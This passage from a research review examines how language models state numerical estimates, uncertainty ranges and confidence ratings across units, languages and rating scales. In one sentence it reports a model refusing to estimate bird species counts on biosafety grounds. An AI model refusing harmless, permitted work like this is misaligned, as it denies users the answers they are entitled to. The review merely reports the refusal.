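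Among the remedies tested, naming the script in the prompt did not noticeably help. Replacing "plus" or "times" with a word from a language that uses the script did help, as did writing the whole prompt in that language. Models therefore seem to handle Bengali digits better in a Bengali sentence than in an English one, so a test that changes only the digits may overstate the difficulty a Bengali speaker would have.

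Accuracy also fell as the number of tokens per digit rose. Rare digits often take several tokens each, which makes long numbers harder to process. This is a correlation, and scripts that need many tokens are also rare in training data, but the correlation held when Reddy and colleagues controlled for script.

When the models could answer in any format, most of the large ones treated 922.436,38 much like the plain number, except Gemini 2.5 Pro. This format did worst when the models had to copy it. Reddy and colleagues suggest this is because groups of digits separated by full stops often appear in training data as internet addresses, which nobody does arithmetic with. A test of estimates should therefore let the model choose its number format.

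All these arithmetic questions included the numbers needed to answer them. The results don't show how well a model would do if asked to give, in Thai digits, a distance that wasn't in the question.

### Confidence in other languages

A model may give the same estimate in two languages but with different levels of confidence. In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) studied two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, in English, French, Spanish, Polish, Russian and Japanese. One of their two datasets included questions whose answers were numbers (with or without units), names, dates or short phrases. Each model answered and then stated its confidence from 0 to 100 in the language of the question.

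The researchers measured calibration by sorting answers into ten groups by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and the share of right answers. They also trained a *probe*, a simple formula that predicts from the model's internal state whether an answer is right. They trained it only on French, then applied it to the other languages. These results are for Qwen3 8B on the dataset with numerical questions.

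| Language | Answers right | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, French-trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 18% | 59 points | 20 points |
| Russian | 13% | 61 points | 16 points |
| Japanese | 12% | 72 points | 16 points |

The model gave so few right answers that errors this large must come mainly from overconfidence. If they came entirely from overconfidence, its average stated confidence was about 77% in Spanish and 84% in Japanese, although it was right less often in Japanese. Its stated confidence therefore did not fall with its accuracy and may have risen.

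The probe did much better on calibration, which suggests that the model represents some information about whether an answer is right similarly across languages. The probe was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones in languages unlike French. Given one right and one wrong answer, it ranked the right one higher 82% of the time in Spanish but 64% in Japanese, where the model's stated confidence did slightly better at 67%.

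Kyriakou and colleagues pooled all question types, so their results don't show whether confidence is better or worse for a number with a unit than for a name. In any case, the probability that "1,000 km" is correct gives little indication of how far off that figure might be.

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, found a similar weakness in multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Confidence was better calibrated in English than in the other six. Of the four kinds of confidence they compared, probabilities taken directly from the model's output were the best calibrated and confidence stated as a number was the worst. Differences between languages matter to a developer who accepts answers above a fixed confidence level. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports that the same threshold gave unequal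 results across 51 languages, and that translating the inputs narrowed the differences.

Replacing the number with words such as "probably" would not remove the problem. Terranova and colleagues asked native speakers what range of confidence they took from phrases written by GPT-5 mini. Italian and Hindi speakers gave higher figures than speakers of other languages for phrases meant to convey the least certainty, and Japanese speakers gave lower figures for phrases meant to convey high certainty. The phrases themselves differed between languages, which may account for some of this, and at most ten people rated each one. Even so, a translated hedge may not convey the same probability as the original.

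No published study appears to have asked a model for a numerical interval around the same quantity in two languages. The nearest equivalent, *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026), applied conformal prediction to multiple-choice medical questions. This method uses questions with known answers to decide how many options to include in a set so that it contains the right one at a chosen rate, here 90%. A Qwen model's sets came close to that rate in both languages, but they contained 56–68% of the options in English and 73–82% in Arabic. The method adjusts the size of the sets to reach the chosen rate, so the extra uncertainty in Arabic appeared as larger sets. The Arabic and English questions were different, so the Arabic ones may just have been harder.

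Researchers could easily test this directly by asking a model for a straight-line distance and a 90% interval in English and in Yorùbá, using kilometres and ordinary digits in both languages and repeating each question several times.

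## Uncertainty ranges around numerical estimates

If a model based all its answers about a quantity on one probability distribution, its range in ounces would match its range in millions of ounces, its 95% interval would contain its 80% interval, and the quantiles it gave in one conversation would fit the mean and standard deviation it gave in another. If the ranges do not fit together, the amount of uncertainty a user sees depends partly on how they asked.

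### Coverage falls as the numbers grow

The benchmark *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, April 2026) tested 11 models on 1,000 forecasting questions, such as how large the 2025 shortfall in silver supply would be. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026. In the main test, the models could search about 320,000 news articles from before that period, and then gave a median and a 90% interval. No model's intervals contained the correct answer for as many as 90% of the questions.

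| Model | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.1% |
| Grok 4 | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 62.7% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 61.5% |

These models are older than the leading ones of late 2026. Their ranges were too narrow, but every model tended to give relatively wider ranges on questions where its estimate was further off.

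Coverage also fell as the true answer grew. Most models' intervals contained the answer more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. For these large answers, several models' intervals contained it less than 50% of the time. Qin and Andriushchenko conclude that a poor sense of scale is a key weakness in forecasting.

The pattern suggests that ranges might depend on the unit, because the unit determines how large the number is. The question about the silver shortfall asked for millions of ounces, so the answer was 117.6. In single ounces, it would have been 117,600,000. If large numbers make a model's ranges too narrow, asking for single ounces should lower its coverage.

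But the large and small numbers came from different questions. An answer between 1 and 10 might be a count of seats or goals, where a range of 3–7 includes half the possible answers. Answers above 100,000 are more likely to be populations or sums of money, which may be harder to predict. Sorting questions by their true answers also biases the comparison somewhat. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a range of 20,000–90,000 and the answer turns out to be 110,000, the miss counts against the group above 100,000, even though the whole range was below that.

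### The same question in thousands and in millions

A tester could separate the effect of a number's size from that of the question's difficulty by asking each question several times and changing only the unit. For example, the tester could ask for the silver shortfall in ounces, thousands of ounces and millions of ounces. Unlike currencies, these units can be converted without an exchange rate, which a model might lack.

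Each version of a question would need its own conversation and several repeats. All versions should come with the same background text, because a model that does its own searches might find different articles each time. The tester would convert the answers to one unit, then compare the medians, both ends of the range, and the ratio of the upper end to the lower. With 1,000 questions, a difference of about four percentage points in coverage between two units would be unlikely to arise by chance.

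No published study appears to have run this test. It could usefully include the model's default unit, since Bui and colleagues found that point estimates were usually best in that unit. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1 for Montreal's population in 2027, it answered in millions and added an unrequested range of 4.52 to 4.96 million. Asking for the number of people instead would move it away from that default.

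The test would also show how often models answer in the wrong unit. Qin and Andriushchenko ask twice in their prompt for the unit that the question specifies, but a model might still write 4.7 where the answer should be 4,700,000. The published coverage figures don't separate these errors from ordinary overconfidence, which needs a different fix.

### Asking for more confidence

A 99% interval should be wider than a 90% interval for the same quantity and miss the true value a tenth as often. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs are Overconfident* using FermiEval, a set of rough estimation questions from a school science competition. One question is how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. Answers are written as exponents of ten, so 13 means 10¹³, or ten trillion.

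The main models tested, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, were small and are now old. Their 99% intervals contained the right answer about 65% of the time. This share stayed roughly the same when the models were asked for different confidence levels. For GPT-4o-mini, it was 63% for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% intervals and 64% for 99% intervals.

Newer models give wider ranges when asked for higher confidence, but not wide enough. When Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals, coverage fell further short of the target at each higher level. Not specifying a confidence level made the ranges worse, and GPT-5.4's coverage fell from 75% to 68%.

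Epstein and colleagues propose a "perception tunnel" explanation, in which a model has one distribution for the quantity but each answer draws on only a slice of it. The slice contains a fixed share β of the probability, and its position varies randomly between answers. A 99% interval computed from the slice therefore contains only 0.99β of the full distribution, and a 90% interval contains 0.90β. If β is 0.65 and the full distribution is well calibrated, coverage should be 59%, 62% and 64% for 90%, 95% and 99% intervals, which is close to GPT-4o-mini's results.

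If this account is right, asking the model repeatedly would recover the full range. For a 90% interval, one would collect many lower and upper bounds, then take the 5% quantile of the lower bounds and the 95% quantile of the upper bounds. A model's ranges in kilometres and miles could also disagree merely because the two answers drew on different slices, so ranges need repeated runs as much as point estimates do.

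Flat coverage is weak evidence for the theory, because a model that gave a range of its usual width whatever the requested confidence level would produce the same pattern. Repeated runs could help distinguish the two explanations. Under the theory, the lower bound should vary widely between runs, from the bottom of the distribution to about its 35% quantile, so the theory is wrong if the bounds hardly change.

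### Asking for the range in another format

A tester can also get a range from a model without asking for one. Epstein and colleagues built ranges from the powers of ten that GPT-4o-mini rated most probable as the first token of its answer. These ranges contained the right answer 85%, 89% and 90% of the time at the three levels, far more often than the ranges the model stated. The two methods therefore gave quite different measures of the model's uncertainty about the same questions. At the 90% level, however, the probability-based ranges scored worse than the stated ones on a measure that also penalises width.

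In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and Andreas asked models to estimate 178 statistics that are unlikely to appear in print, such as the average weight of US adults with diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. They compared three formats for stating each estimate as a distribution: a type of distribution chosen by the model, with its parameters; five quantiles; or a mean and standard deviation. For GPT-4o and o4-mini, the format made no consequential difference to accuracy or calibration.

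As with scores in different units, answers can perform equally well without agreeing. Suppose a model describes a price with a lognormal distribution (the logarithm of the price follows a bell curve) with parameters μ = 3.4 and σ = 0.5. These imply a median of $30, a mean of $34 and a 90% interval of about $13–68. If the same model gives 5% and 95% quantiles of $25 and $36 in another conversation, the two answers describe different beliefs, even if both ranges contain the true price.

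Every prompt in OpenEstimate also included a "Critical Unit Check" explaining that 3.5 million dollars, expressed in millions, is 3.5 and not 3500000. The prompt that asked for parameters warned against setting μ to 30 when the median is $30, since that would imply a median of about $10 trillion. Llama 3.1 8B still got the units wrong, with errors orders of magnitude larger than the other models', and the researchers left it out of their main analysis. The comparison of formats is therefore weak evidence of how models would do without such warnings.

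The name given to a range may also matter. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models for 400 population statistics, including rates of smoking and obesity. The models' 95% intervals contained the true figure only 9–44% of the time, with Claude Opus 4.5 at about 43% and GPT-5.2 at about 20%. These results differ strikingly from QuantSightBench's, but the questions were not the same and these models could not search.

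The prompt's wording might explain part of the shortfall. A sample prompt asked for "a 95% confidence interval", a term that survey reports use for sampling error. In a survey of several thousand people, that error may be only a percentage point or two. A model that imitated survey reports would give a narrow range even if its own uncertainty was large. Asking instead for "a range with a 95% chance of containing the true figure" would test this, but the study did not vary the term.

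Hobor and colleagues found that raising the models' reasoning effort did not consistently improve coverage. In QuantSightBench, higher effort raised Claude Opus 4.5's coverage from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1's fell from 77% to 76%. Reasoning helped more with point estimates, where writing out the conversion removed most of the large models' deficit in unfamiliar units. A model can write down and follow the steps of a conversion, but there is no such procedure for deciding how wide a range should be.

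### Is there one belief behind the answers?

Some evidence for a single distribution comes from a model's internal state. In *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression*, Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) gave Llama-2-7B, an old open model, sequences of numbers to continue, and drew 100 continuations of each to see how much its answers varied. They then trained probes to predict the median and spread of those answers from the model's internal state before it wrote any digits. The predictions were accurate, and a separate part of the probe identified the right power of ten more than 90% of the time.

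So the model's state already contains information about how much its answers will vary between runs. This variation need not match the range the model would state if asked, as the results for GPT-4o-mini show. The sequences also covered several scales, from −1 to 1 up to −10,000 to 10,000, so a similar experiment on units is possible. One could multiply a sequence by 1,000 and check whether the spread of the answers grows by exactly that factor.

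Another approach compares the probabilities a model states with the actions it chooses. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) asked models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, asked them to choose an action for the same patient. If the stated probability included everything the model had inferred about the diagnosis, also knowing the action should not help predict the true diagnosis. It did help, so the stated probabilities left out some of what the models had inferred. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

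Their test concerned yes-or-no outcomes, but it could extend to ranges. A model could state a range for tomorrow's soft drink sales and separately decide how much stock to order. If switching the question from cans to 24-packs changed how much it ordered but not its stated range, or the reverse, the stated range would be a poor guide to how the model acts.

### Ranges that must nest

Biologists group species into genera, genera into families and families into orders, so a genus can never contain more species than its family. *A Calibration Benchmark for LLM Beliefs Across a Taxonomic Hierarchy* (DanRKAlex, 2026) used this to test six models on birds. Each model gave 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for the number of species in a group, in a separate session for each group so it could not see its earlier answers.

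The rule applies to every quantile. If the genus cannot have more species than the family, then the chance that the family has at most 40 species cannot exceed the chance that the genus has at most 40. So the 10% quantile, median and 90% quantile for the genus must each be no higher than the same quantile for the family.

The test found only two strict violations, both by Claude Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also sometimes gave a genus and its family the same size, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 did not. Equal sizes can be correct, because some families contain only one genus, but DanRKAlex checked the models' written reasoning and found that they had confused the two levels. Claude Fable 5 refused to answer, citing biosafety.

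The sample had only 54 items for each of the six models. Even if every item were an independent check, a model with no violations could still have a true violation rate of about 5%. DanRKAlex estimates that telling Sonnet 5 and Opus apart would take more than 3,000 items.

Another account of the test, *Testing whether LLMs know what they don't know*, reports that no model gave its quantiles in reverse order, but questions whether the models understood them. It suggests that asking for each percentage separately might produce different numbers. Doing so would be a useful extension, because a model that writes three quantiles in one reply can keep them in order based only on what it has already written.

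### Scores that change with the unit

Because enormous ranges would reach 100% coverage, QuantSightBench and FermiEval also use versions of the *interval score*, which Robert Winkler published in 1972. For an interval from l to u, a true value y and a permitted miss rate α (0.1 for a 90% interval), the score is

S = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval),

where the distance is zero if y lies inside. Lower scores are better. If the interval is 800–1,300 km and the true distance is 1,400 km, the width adds 500 and the miss adds 20 × 100, for a total of 2,500.

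The score rewards honest ranges. Moving the upper end out by 1 km always adds one penalty point, but it removes 20 whenever the true value lies above that end. Widening the range therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of the true value lying above it is more than one in 20, so the best upper end is the 95% quantile. By the same argument, the best lower end is the 5% quantile.

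Converting the interval to metres multiplies the score by 1,000. This is harmless if every question's score is multiplied by the same factor, but an average over different kinds of quantity depends on the unit chosen for each. Suppose two models each answer one question about a distance and one about a weight.

| | Distance score | Weight score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, distance in km | 300 | 50 | 175 |
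| Model B, distance in km | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Model A, distance in metres | 300,000 | 50 | 150,025 |
| Model B, distance in metres | 200,000 | 200 | 100,100 |

Model A wins in kilometres and model B wins in metres, although neither has changed its answers.

To avoid this, Qin and Andriushchenko take logarithms of the bounds and the true value before computing the score:

S_log = (log u − log l) + (2/α) × (distance from log y to the interval from log l to log u).

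Multiplying l, u and y by the same factor adds an equal amount to all three logarithms, so the differences between them don't change. With natural logarithms, the example above scores 1.97 in kilometres, metres or miles. Converting miles per gallon to litres per 100 km also leaves the logarithmic score unchanged, because taking a reciprocal only swaps the two ends of the range. The score still rewards honest ranges, because the logarithm of a quantile is the same quantile on the logarithmic scale.

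The score uses logarithms, so it doesn't work for zero or negative numbers, such as a company's loss or a temperature of −5 °C. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit also changes the score, even when all the numbers are positive, because the conversion adds 32.

The logarithmic score also penalizes unit errors heavily. A narrow 90% interval that is too low by a factor of 1,000 scores about 138. One such error in every 20 questions would add about 7 to a model's average score, and GPT-5.4's average was 7.3. For answers above 100,000, most models averaged more than 10, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 23.7. A few answers in the wrong unit could account for much of these averages, but there may have been none. Reporting the median score as well would help show whether a few very high scores raised the averages.

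### Repairs that change with the unit

Conformal prediction, which the medical study in Arabic and English used to choose sets of options, can also widen numerical ranges until they reach the intended coverage. Epstein and colleagues describe a common version. It needs n calibration questions with known answers. For each one, the tester computes how far the true value lies outside the model's interval:

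s = max(l − y, y − u).

The result is negative if the true value is inside the interval. The tester sorts these results from smallest to largest and takes the one in position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up, as the correction, q. Every new interval then runs from l − q to u + q.

For 80% intervals and four calibration questions, the position is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so q is the largest of the four numbers. The table gives question D in two units. Its last column shows how far the true value lies outside the interval as a ratio, and a ratio below 1 means the true value is inside.

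| Question | Interval | True distance | s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400–500 km | 520 km | 20 | 1.04 |
| B | 900–1,100 km | 1,150 km | 50 | 1.05 |
| C | 200–260 km | 230 km | −30 | 0.88 |
| D in kilometres | 2–3 km | 3.6 km | 0.6 | 1.20 |
| D in metres | 2,000–3,000 m | 3,600 m | 600 | 1.20 |

With all four questions in kilometres, q is 50, so a new interval of 800–1,300 km becomes 750–1,350 km. If the tester restates only question D in metres, q becomes 600, and the same new interval becomes 200–1,900 km. Changing the unit in a question about something else has made the final interval nearly three times as wide.

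A logarithmic correction avoids the problem. The tester computes s from the logarithms of l, u and y, which amounts to using the ratios in the last column. The largest ratio is 1.20 in either unit. The tester then divides the lower end of the new interval by 1.2 and multiplies the upper end by 1.2, which gives 667–1,560 km whichever unit question D used.

A calibration set that includes prices, populations and percentages has no common unit, so someone has to choose one for each question, and an additive correction depends on all those choices. Conformal prediction still achieves its intended coverage on average, provided that new questions come from the same pool as the calibration questions, but the individual ranges can be unhelpful. For example, a correction of 600 is negligible for a country's population but makes the range for a percentage too wide to be useful.

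FermiEval's answers are powers of ten, so the additive correction is already logarithmic, and adding 1 to the upper end of a range multiplies that bound by ten. The correction brought coverage close to the requested level for all the main models and cut the interval score at the 99% level by more than half.

Hobor and colleagues solve the problem in another way. Their statistics ranged from proportions below 1 to measurements in the thousands, so they divide each error by the width of the model's interval, which cancels the unit. If the model's best guess is ŷ and its interval runs from l to u, the repaired interval runs from ŷ − q(u − l) to ŷ + q(u − l). They report that q was typically between 2 and 5 and conclude that the intervals had to expand by the same factors. But their formula extends the interval by q widths on each side of the best guess, so the repaired intervals were typically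 4–10 times as wide as the originals.

Such large corrections can produce impossible values. With a best guess of 1,000 km, an interval of 800–1,300 km and q = 2, the corrected interval is 0–2,000 km, and any larger q makes the lower end negative. A logarithmic correction never takes the interval below zero, but it can't be used for quantities that might be negative.

The next table shows whether the correction for other questions stays the same when one calibration question changes its unit.

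| Correction | Kilometres to metres | Celsius to Fahrenheit | Miles per gallon to litres per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | No | No | No |
| Scaled by interval width | Yes | Yes | No |
| Logarithmic | Yes | No | Yes |

None of these repairs makes a model's ranges agree with each other. If a model answers one question with 800–1,300 km and the other with 550–700 miles, widening both ranges by a factor of 1.2 produces 667–1,560 km and 738–1,352 km, so the second is still much narrower.

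### Testing models the way psychologists test people

People's ranges also depend on the unit. Zimmerman, Spiller, Reinholtz and Maglio showed this in six online experiments with more than 1,600 people, published in *Cognition* in 2025. Participants were randomly assigned to one of two equivalent measures and gave an 80% interval for a quantity in that measure. UCLA Anderson Review's *Change a Unit of Measurement and Watch People Magnify Uncertainties* summarises the paper, and Zimmerman's doctoral dissertation, *Essays on the Uncertainty of Continuous Outcomes* (2022), gives an earlier and fuller account of the work.

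In one experiment, 167 people estimated either the weekly revenue or the weekly profit of a fortune teller who paid a fixed $1,500 to rent a booth. Profit is always revenue minus $1,500, so the uncertainty ranges for the two should be equally wide. The average width was $1,123 for revenue and $901 for profit, a difference that only just reached statistical significance.

In another experiment, 239 people estimated a shop's egg sales on one day. The typical range was 263 eggs wide when people answered in single eggs and 650 eggs wide when they answered in dozens. The width expressed in dozens should have been one-twelfth of the number expressed in eggs, but it was about one-fifth. The published paper includes a similar experiment in which 587 people estimated sales of seltzer in cans, 8-packs or 24-packs, and the error grew with the size of the pack. In University of Colorado Boulder's *How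 numbers can trick your brain* (2026), Reinholtz says that a range of 30–40 twelve-packs sounds fairly precise, but the same range in cans spans 120 and sounds much less certain.

The remaining experiments used reciprocals. Zimmerman (2021), a conference poster, reports one in which 294 people estimated how petrol prices vary across the US, either in dollars per gallon or in gallons per $40. People tended to give fairly symmetric ranges in whichever measure they used, which is inconsistent because a range that is symmetric in one measure is asymmetric in the other. For example, a range of $2.80–3.60 per gallon is symmetric around $3.20, but the equivalent range for $40 is 11.1–14.3 gallons around 12.5, which extends 1.8 gallons above the middle and 1.4 below. After Zimmerman converted all the answers to dollars per gallon, the upper part of the typical range was 1.36 times as long as the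 lower part for people who had answered in that measure, and 2.2 times as long for those who had answered in gallons. An experiment with exchange rates between the dollar and the Turkish lira gave a similar result.

The researchers conclude that people "seem to reason about uncertainty in the metric that is provided to them", rather than starting from a fixed sense of how uncertain a quantity is and converting it to the unit in the question.

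The experiments would transfer easily to language models, and each would test for a different inconsistency. A model that always gives a range of 20% either side of its best guess would give matching ranges in cans and 24-packs. But its range would be $1,000 wide for revenue of $2,500 and only $400 wide for the corresponding profit of $1,000. The petrol question would also expose the inconsistency, because a range that is symmetric in dollars per gallon cannot be symmetric in gallons per $40. A test that only changed kilometres to miles would not reveal it.

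This design would be stronger with models than with people. Each person in these experiments used only one measure, so the results show that groups disagreed, not that any individual contradicted themselves. A tester can give both versions to the same model in separate conversations, repeat each one many times, and compare the answers pair by pair. The prompt can state the rent or the number of cans in a pack, so that a missing fact couldn't explain any failure.

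The tester should also record the best guess along with the range. In the egg experiment, Zimmerman expected people who answered in dozens to give higher estimates and wider ranges, because both follow from adjusting too little for the unit. A range twice as wide around an estimate twice as high has the same relative width. If a model gave such answers, that would suggest a fault in its point estimates, but its relative uncertainty might still be consistent.

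## Confidence reported on different number scales

When a model rates its confidence in an answer, the response scale works like a unit. A rating of 95 out of 100 means the same as 19 out of 20, so a model that gives one should give the other when the scale changes. Let l be the lowest number on the scale, u the highest and c the model's rating. The rating then stands for a confidence of

(c − l) / (u − l).

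On a 0–100 scale, 95 stands for 95% confidence. On a 60–100 scale, the same confidence lies 95% of the way from 60 to 100, at 60 + 0.95 × 40 = 98. A model that repeats 95 on the second scale has lowered its reported confidence to (95 − 60) / 40, or 87.5%.

The conversion works only if the lowest number on each scale means no confidence and the highest means full confidence. Someone could read 60 on a 60–100 scale as a 60% chance of being right, so the prompt has to state that 60 means no confidence.

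Rounding can explain some mismatches. A model that rounded every rating to a multiple of five would answer 95 on both scales if its confidence were between 92.5% and 93.75%. At any other confidence level, two answers of 95 would contradict each other.

### Favourite numbers

In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six main models roughly 3,100 questions on general knowledge, school mathematics and common misconceptions. After each answer, the model rated its confidence with a whole number. Every prompt defined the lowest number as no confidence and the highest as absolute certainty. They varied how fine the scale was (from 0–5 to 0–100), raised its lower bound to 20, 40 or 60, and tried irregular ranges such as 0–73 and 3–38.

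On the 0–100 scale, each model's three most common ratings made up 78–92% of its answers, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 available numbers.

| Model | Most common rating | Share of answers with that rating | Share of those answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 90 | 39% | 76% |
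| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 | 56% | 71% |

*Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, 2026) reports the same pattern in Qwen3-32B. On one classification dataset, the model used only eight different confidence ratings and gave exactly 95% more than half the time.

When GPT-5.2 rated its confidence in its answers to the general knowledge questions on a 0–20 scale instead of a 0–100 scale, the entropy of its ratings, a measure of their variety, rose from 1.48 to 2.85 bits. That is the difference between about three equally common numbers and about seven. Every multiple of five on the 0–100 scale has an exact match on the 0–20 scale, so converting the ratings could not have made them more varied. Some of the 0–20 ratings must therefore express a different confidence from the 0–100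 ratings for the same questions.

Raising the lower bound to 60 had the opposite effect. On the 0–100 scale, the middle 90% of GPT-5.2's ratings covered 12.4% of the range on average. They would still have covered 12.4% of the new 40-point range if the model had converted them correctly, and 31% if it had repeated its old numbers. They actually covered 7.2%, or about three points. All six models bunched their ratings near 100, and GPT-5.2's calibration error rose from 8 to 16 points.

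On the 0–73 scale, multiples of five made up 71–83% of the ratings, though they are only a fifth of the available numbers. Between 2% and 6% of ratings fell clearly outside the range. Out-of-range ratings were most common on the 3–38 scale, at 9% for GPT-5.2 and 21% for Qwen3-30B.

Dai and Wang treat clustering at numbers like 50 or 70 on the 0–73 scale as a sign that models rely on number habits. The ratings outside the range are better evidence, because no correct conversion could produce them. A rating of 70 could come from a model that correctly converted 95% confidence to 69 and then rounded.

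### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Confidence is useful if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Dai and Wang measure this with meta-d′, which psychologists use to study how well people judge their own answers. They choose a cut-off, such as 90% confidence, and find the share of right answers and the share of wrong answers rated above it. They then convert each share to a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, and subtract the position for wrong answers from the position for right answers. If the shares are equal, the result is zero and confidence gives no information about correctness. GPT-5.2 scored 1.84 on the 0–100 scale, which is about the result if 82% of right answers and 18% of wrong ones are above the cut-off.

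Dai and Wang then divide this by a similar measure of how well right and wrong answers could be told apart. The result is the model's efficiency, and a score of 1 means its confidence reflected all the available information.

| Model | 0–100 | 0–20 | 60–100 | 0–73 | 3–38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
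| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.40 |

Every model did best on the 0–20 scale, but the advantage was modest. GPT-5.2's efficiency rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and its meta-d′ from 1.84 to 1.92. That roughly equals moving one more right answer in a hundred above the cut-off and one more wrong answer in a hundred below it. Dai and Wang found an advantage of the same size when they tested two models at higher temperatures and GPT-5.2 alone under two other prompts.

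The 0–20 scale also improved calibration, but most of the gain depended on how Dai and Wang grouped answers by confidence to calculate the error. With groups of equal width, such as 80–90% and 90–100%, GPT-5.2's error on general knowledge fell from 8.2 points on the 0–100 scale to 5.4 on the 0–20 scale. With the same number of answers in each group, it fell only from 5.1 to 4.8. When most ratings are 90, 95 or 100, the grouping can affect the measured error more than the scale does.

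The much larger drop on the 60–100 scale could come from rounding. A step of five on that scale equals 12.5 percentage points of confidence, so a model that answers in multiples of five would report any confidence above about 81% as either 95 or 100. Most of the ratings it gave on the 0–100 scale would merge into those two numbers. Dai and Wang are probably right to attribute the bunching to a preference for certain numbers, but the model could still distinguish levels of confidence more finely than its ratings show.

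### Stable confidence that ignores the answer

A model could pass every test of consistency across number scales by always reporting the equivalent of 95%. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each, and compared several ways of assigning confidence. They showed that even a well-calibrated model could report the same confidence for every question.

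One of these was a constant predictor, which sets its confidence by how hard each question is, without using the answers themselves. If answers to a question are right 60% of the time, it gives all ten answers a confidence of 60%. In the table, "ranking" is the chance that a right answer drawn at random from all the questions gets higher confidence than a wrong one drawn the same way, with ties counted as half.

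| Method | Calibration error | Ranking | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows which answers are right | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Constant predictor | 0.01 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Always 50% | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Random 0% or 100%, weighted by difficulty | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.18 |

The constant predictor looks excellent on calibration and quite good on ranking, because right answers are more common on easy questions. But it can't help someone choose between two different answers to the same question. Sensitivity reveals this problem because it measures how much more the confidence differs between answers with different meanings than between answers with the same meaning. Stability doesn't reveal it, because it measures only whether answers with the same meaning get the same confidence.

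Xia and colleagues then tested ten real methods of estimating confidence on 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral, all old by late 2026. They reworded the instructions in ten ways to test robustness and sampled ten answers to each question to test stability and sensitivity. Most methods scored above 0.9 out of 1 on robustness and stability but below 0.3 on sensitivity.

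When models stated their confidence as a number, stability was 0.98 or higher on all four datasets, and sensitivity was between 0.03 and 0.08. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, stated confidence was very stable but had a calibration error of 61 points.

Low sensitivity can be appropriate, since two wrong answers may both deserve low confidence. Xia and colleagues therefore separated the cases where one answer was right and the other wrong. The sensitivity of stated confidence was 0.089 in those cases and 0.084 in the rest, so stated confidence barely responded to the difference that matters most, whether an answer is right. A method that asks the model whether its answer is true and reads the probability of the word "True" did better, with sensitivity rising from 0.23 to 0.35.

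A real method that is close to the constant predictor had the best average rank across all measures. It estimates confidence from the model's internal state after it reads the question but before it answers, so its sensitivity is exactly zero. It might help a developer decide which questions to send to a stronger model, but it can't choose between answers.

In a smaller experiment, Xia and colleagues kept each answer the same and asked for confidence in seven ways, including on scales of 0–1, 0–100% and 0–10 and as phrases such as "highly likely". Ratings of the same answer had an average standard deviation of 8.7 percentage points across these versions, compared with 1.4 points when only the instruction for answering the question changed. The number scales agreed with each other better than with the phrases. Part of the disagreement comes from converting phrases to numbers. For example,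 "almost certain" counted as 95%, so a model that was completely certain had no phrase to express that. Models with up to 32 billion parameters were less consistent than larger ones.

### When the measurement changes the result

Researchers often compare a model's stated confidence with its *token confidence*, which they calculate from the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its answer. Kim and Kang (2026) show in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* that the result can depend on how researchers measure token confidence. They tested five open models with 7–9 billion parameters on four datasets. For each of the 20 model–dataset pairs, they fixed the model's answers, its stated confidence and the right-or-wrong labels, then measured token confidence after different prompts.

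Token confidence in the same answers averaged 73% when measured after the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a short guess and a probability, but 15% when measured after the bare question. Switching between these prompts changed the gap in calibration error between stated and token confidence by 29 points on average, about as much as the whole gap after the bare question (30 points). In 8 of the 20 combinations, the switch reversed which kind of confidence was better calibrated.

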